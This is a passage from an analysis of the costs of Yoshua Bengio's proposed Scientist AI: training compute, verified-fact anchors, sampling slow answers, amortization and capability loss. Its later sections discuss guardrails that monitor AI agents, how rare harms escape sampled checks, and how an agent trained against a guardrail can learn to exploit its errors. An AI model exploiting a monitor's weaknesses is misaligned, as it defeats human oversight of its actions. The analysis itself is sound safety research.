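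If the system explained every record during training, the whole run would take about twelve times as much computation as training an ordinary model on the original text. If it explained one record in fourteen, the explanations would add only about half to the computation needed to train on the records. Bengio expects the two approaches to need similar amounts of computation, which is plausible only if the system explains a small share of the records or the explanations are very short. A fair comparison would also count the large amount of computation companies already use to have models write long chains of reasoning during reinforcement learning, which Scientist AI would do without.

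### Where more facts would come from

Anchors are cheap in some subjects and almost impossible to buy in others:

| Subject | Possible source of anchors | Cost of one more |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programs | Running them | About a thousandth of a cent for a second of processor time |
| Mathematics | Proofs checked by a computer | Very little for routine results, possibly months of work for hard ones |
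| Weather and astronomy | Instrument logs | Very little once the instrument is running |
| Medicine | Data from clinical trials | Often millions of dollars |
| Psychology | Data from repeated experiments | Anything from a short online study to years of work |
| History | Dating of objects, surviving physical traces | High, and most questions have no such evidence |
| People's intentions | None | No amount of money buys one |

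Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers could not train a Scientist AI without any verified facts. He said these facts mainly teach the model the wording that marks a claim as fact, so it matters little whether they concern the subject someone later asks about. His most important source of them is computer programs. On this view, verified facts would cost almost nothing, since a billion one-second program runs would cost around $10,000.

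The model would learn the syntax from those runs, but it also needs anchors to learn which sources are accurate and to separate the truth from expert opinion. A billion program outputs contain almost no information about whether clinicians are right about supplements. Anchors that would help with that question, such as trial results, are expensive. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median trial supporting a new drug's approval in the United States cost $19 million. At that price, the C$300 million that Canada and Germany committed to LawZero would pay for about a dozen trials. A supplement trial should be much cheaper, but a developer would need thousands of results.

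Repeated experiments provide more useful data for the effort because they sometimes show that the published literature was wrong. The Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, repeated 100 psychology experiments and reported in 2015 that 36% of the repetitions gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. A Predictor that merely repeated published findings would predict these results badly. But each result concerns one experiment, so the model still has to infer whether the general claim is true.

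In his 2025 talk, Bengio conceded that verified facts won't supply much training data for factual syntax. The forced latent variable makes up for this without new measurements, but it can't replace verified facts as anchors where the model has only the sources.

Developers could reduce the data and computation needed by accepting less certain facts. Bengio suggested that scientific observations might need their own syntax, since instruments are noisy and some experimenters cheat, and he was fairly sure that a small percentage of errors wouldn't make much difference. But a false record can do damage when the model treats it as certain, so accepting less certain facts would be safe only if the new syntax let the model treat observations as uncertain.

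### The price of a slow answer

Once the model is trained, a direct answer takes one evaluation of the Predictor. Suppose a slow answer uses 32 sampled explanations, each with eight statements. The Predictor evaluates the eight statements in turn, then the question itself given their truth values:

$$32 \times (8 + 1) = 288 \text{ evaluations}.$$

A guardrail needs two probabilities of harm, one for releasing an answer and one for withholding it, so a slow check takes 576, not counting the Explainer's own computation.

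Those 32 samples don't buy much precision. Each explanation leads to a probability between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation of these values is at most 0.5. If the samples are independent, the standard error of their average over $K$ explanations is at most

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{K}},$$

which is about 0.09 for 32 explanations. Getting it down to 0.01 in the worst case takes 2,500 explanations, or 22,500 evaluations. The supplement question from earlier, where each sample gave either 0.9 or 0.02, is a bit easier. With 32 samples the standard error is about 0.07.

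Sampling is the wrong method when the Explainer writes a single short list of statements. Eight statements have only 256 combinations of truth values, so the system can compute the exact average for that list in 511 evaluations. With 20 statements this would take more than two million evaluations, so sampling makes sense for long lists. It also makes sense when the Explainer writes many different lists.

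Rare harms are harder to detect by sampling than the worst-case formula suggests. Suppose an action is disastrous only if a certain statement is true, and the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.001. In about 97% of cases, none of the 32 samples will include it, and the guardrail will detect no risk. The system would need about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of including it. It would take far less computation to evaluate the harm once with the statement true and once with it false, then weight the two results by their probabilities. But this works only if the Explainer has listed the statement.

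### Moving the cost into training

Developers can avoid paying for a slow answer every time by training the Predictor's fast answer to match it. This is called *amortized inference*, because the system does the expensive calculation during training and spreads its cost over all later queries. If $s$ is the slow answer to a question and $q$ the fast one, training lowers

$$-s \log q - (1-s)\log(1-q).$$

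For a fixed question, this is lowest on average when $q$ equals the average of $s$. Random errors in the slow answers therefore tend to cancel over many updates, and each training question needs only one sampled explanation, which takes nine evaluations. If an update takes as much computation as three more evaluations, training on a billion questions would take the equivalent of 12 billion evaluations. Each later query saves 287 evaluations, so the total saved would exceed the computation used in training after about 42 million queries. A large company running AI agents might reach that number quickly.

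Amortized inference already works very well in some parts of science. In *Real-Time Gravitational Wave Science with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2021), Maximilian Dax and colleagues trained a network to estimate the properties of colliding black holes from detector signals. The network produced posteriors that agreed closely with those from standard methods and cut the time per event from about a day to a minute or less. But the researchers could train it on simulated collisions whose properties they knew. Scientist AI would have no known answers to train on for most questions, so the network that gives its fast answers would have to be trained on its own slow ones.

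Results from language models are more mixed. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta trained a model to directly give the answers it had previously reached through extra steps. This worked for several tasks, including joining the last letters of words, but failed for school mathematics problems that need step-by-step reasoning. Some questions may require more computation than a single run of the network provides.

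Training can also amortize the search for explanations. In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2024), Edward Hu and colleagues, including Bengio, trained a model to produce hidden reasoning steps roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. It learned better from few labelled examples than a model with ordinary fine-tuning. This is the closest existing work to an Explainer, though its tasks were much narrower than explaining why people write what they write.

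Amortization adds its own error because one network has to answer every question. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), Chris Cremer and colleagues found that this was often a major source of error in a common type of image model. Training fast answers to match slow ones also copies any systematic mistake in the slow ones. In Potash's tests, the fast answers of Claude Haiku and DeepSeek had smaller average errors than their slow ones, so this training would probably have made either model's fast answers worse.

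### What it might cost in capability

Bengio and colleagues claim that a Predictor can, in principle, predict as well as an ordinary model given the same data and computation. But a developer with a fixed budget can't keep both the same. If the records are 50% longer, the budget covers only two thirds of the original text.

A formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It predicts a language model's average loss from its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

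$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}.$$

For a 70-billion-parameter model, cutting the training text from 10 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion raises the predicted loss by only about 0.6%. If explaining every record means training takes twelve times as much computation, the same amount of computation covers only about 0.8 trillion tokens of original text, and the predicted loss rises by about 5%, which is a large setback. We can't tell from the formula whether the model would learn enough from the explanations to make up for it.

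Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he expects Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model of the same size, because it has to reason in steps that other parts of the system can check. He also argued that a model which learns the causes behind its data should cope better when circumstances change, since the laws of physics stay the same even when the data look different. Wiblin was sceptical, because companies would presumably invest more in the approach if it made models more capable. Bengio replied that companies hadn't yet seen the mathematics and were too busy competing to consider a different recipe. Wiblin's argument is weak evidence against the idea, since companies often neglect good ideas, but no measurements support Bengio's claim.

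Because developers are barred from starting with a pretrained model, they have to pay for all the training again, and Bengio estimates that a full-scale Predictor would cost billions of dollars. They also have to give up reinforcement learning on the results of the model's own actions, which companies use to teach models practical skills such as navigating a website. Bengio responds that the Predictor can learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next. This should teach it a good deal, but records of other agents may contain few examples of the mistakes the new system would make.

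A cautious model also leaves some questions unanswered. Bengio thinks that if the method doesn't carry over from mathematics and science to subjects like psychology, the model will give probabilities far from both 0 and 1. He considers this desirable in a guardrail, because an uncertain guardrail will block the action.

Small rates of unnecessary refusal add up in long tasks. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, an agent will complete a 100-action task without interruption only 37% of the time. At 0.1%, it will do so about 90% of the time. A company whose agents get stuck most of the time will be tempted to raise the risk threshold, which would also let more harmful actions through.

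### Cheaper versions

The version that requires the least data and computation is to put source tags on whole documents and train an ordinary model on them. A 15-token tag on a 1,000-token page adds 1.5% to the text, and no model has to rewrite the documents. In the experiments described earlier, such tags made training more efficient. But a tag on a newspaper article doesn't distinguish the reporter from the mayor she quotes, and the trained model can still answer questions only as some kind of source.

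Developers can fine-tune an existing model on attributed data with the Scientist AI objective and still ask it whether a statement is true, separately from whether someone wrote it. If they use 50 billion tokens of records, training a 70-billion-parameter model takes about $2\times10^{22}$ operations, or half a percent of the computation used in its original training, not counting any explanations. Bengio would prefer to start from a model that hasn't yet had reinforcement learning. He hopes deception will fall steadily during fine-tuning, without any loss of capability.

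This version gives up the mathematical guarantees. Any loss of capability may also be hard to measure. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most of the open models his team tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. If scores fall after training on attributed data, the attribution might therefore not be the cause.

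A third way to save money is to use the Predictor only to check another system's actions. Wiblin suggested that a checker as capable as the agent it watches would roughly double the computing cost. Bengio agreed, but said a guardrail could need less because it specializes in predicting harm. The doubling estimate seems right for direct answers. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 tokens per action. A checker of the same size reads those tokens once and evaluates two short statements about harm, so it processes about as many tokens as the agent.

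With slow answers, at 20 tokens per evaluation, 576 evaluations come to about 11,500 tokens, and checking an action takes about twelve times as much computation as producing it. Developers could reduce this by using the slow check only when the fast one is uncertain. If that happened for one action in twenty, all the checking together would take about 1.6 times the agent's computation. However, the slow check would then never run on actions that the fast one had confidently but wrongly approved.

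Adding a checker also doesn't change the goals the agent picked up in training. Bengio called the fully adversarial case "hopeless" because any guardrail makes some mistakes, and an agent trained to get past it can learn to find them. His long-term answer is to train the agent and the guardrail together as one network, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's errors. That would require training a full-scale model, which would lose most of the saving in data and computation.

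Developers can also keep the whole design and shrink the model. Bengio wants to train Predictors with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with open models of the same size, trained on the same data. With 10 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens of records, a run would take about $9\times10^{22}$ operations, a seventieth of the full-scale run without explanations. Such a model would be too weak to guard a frontier system, but it would be the only one of these reduced versions to test the method without starting from a pretrained model.
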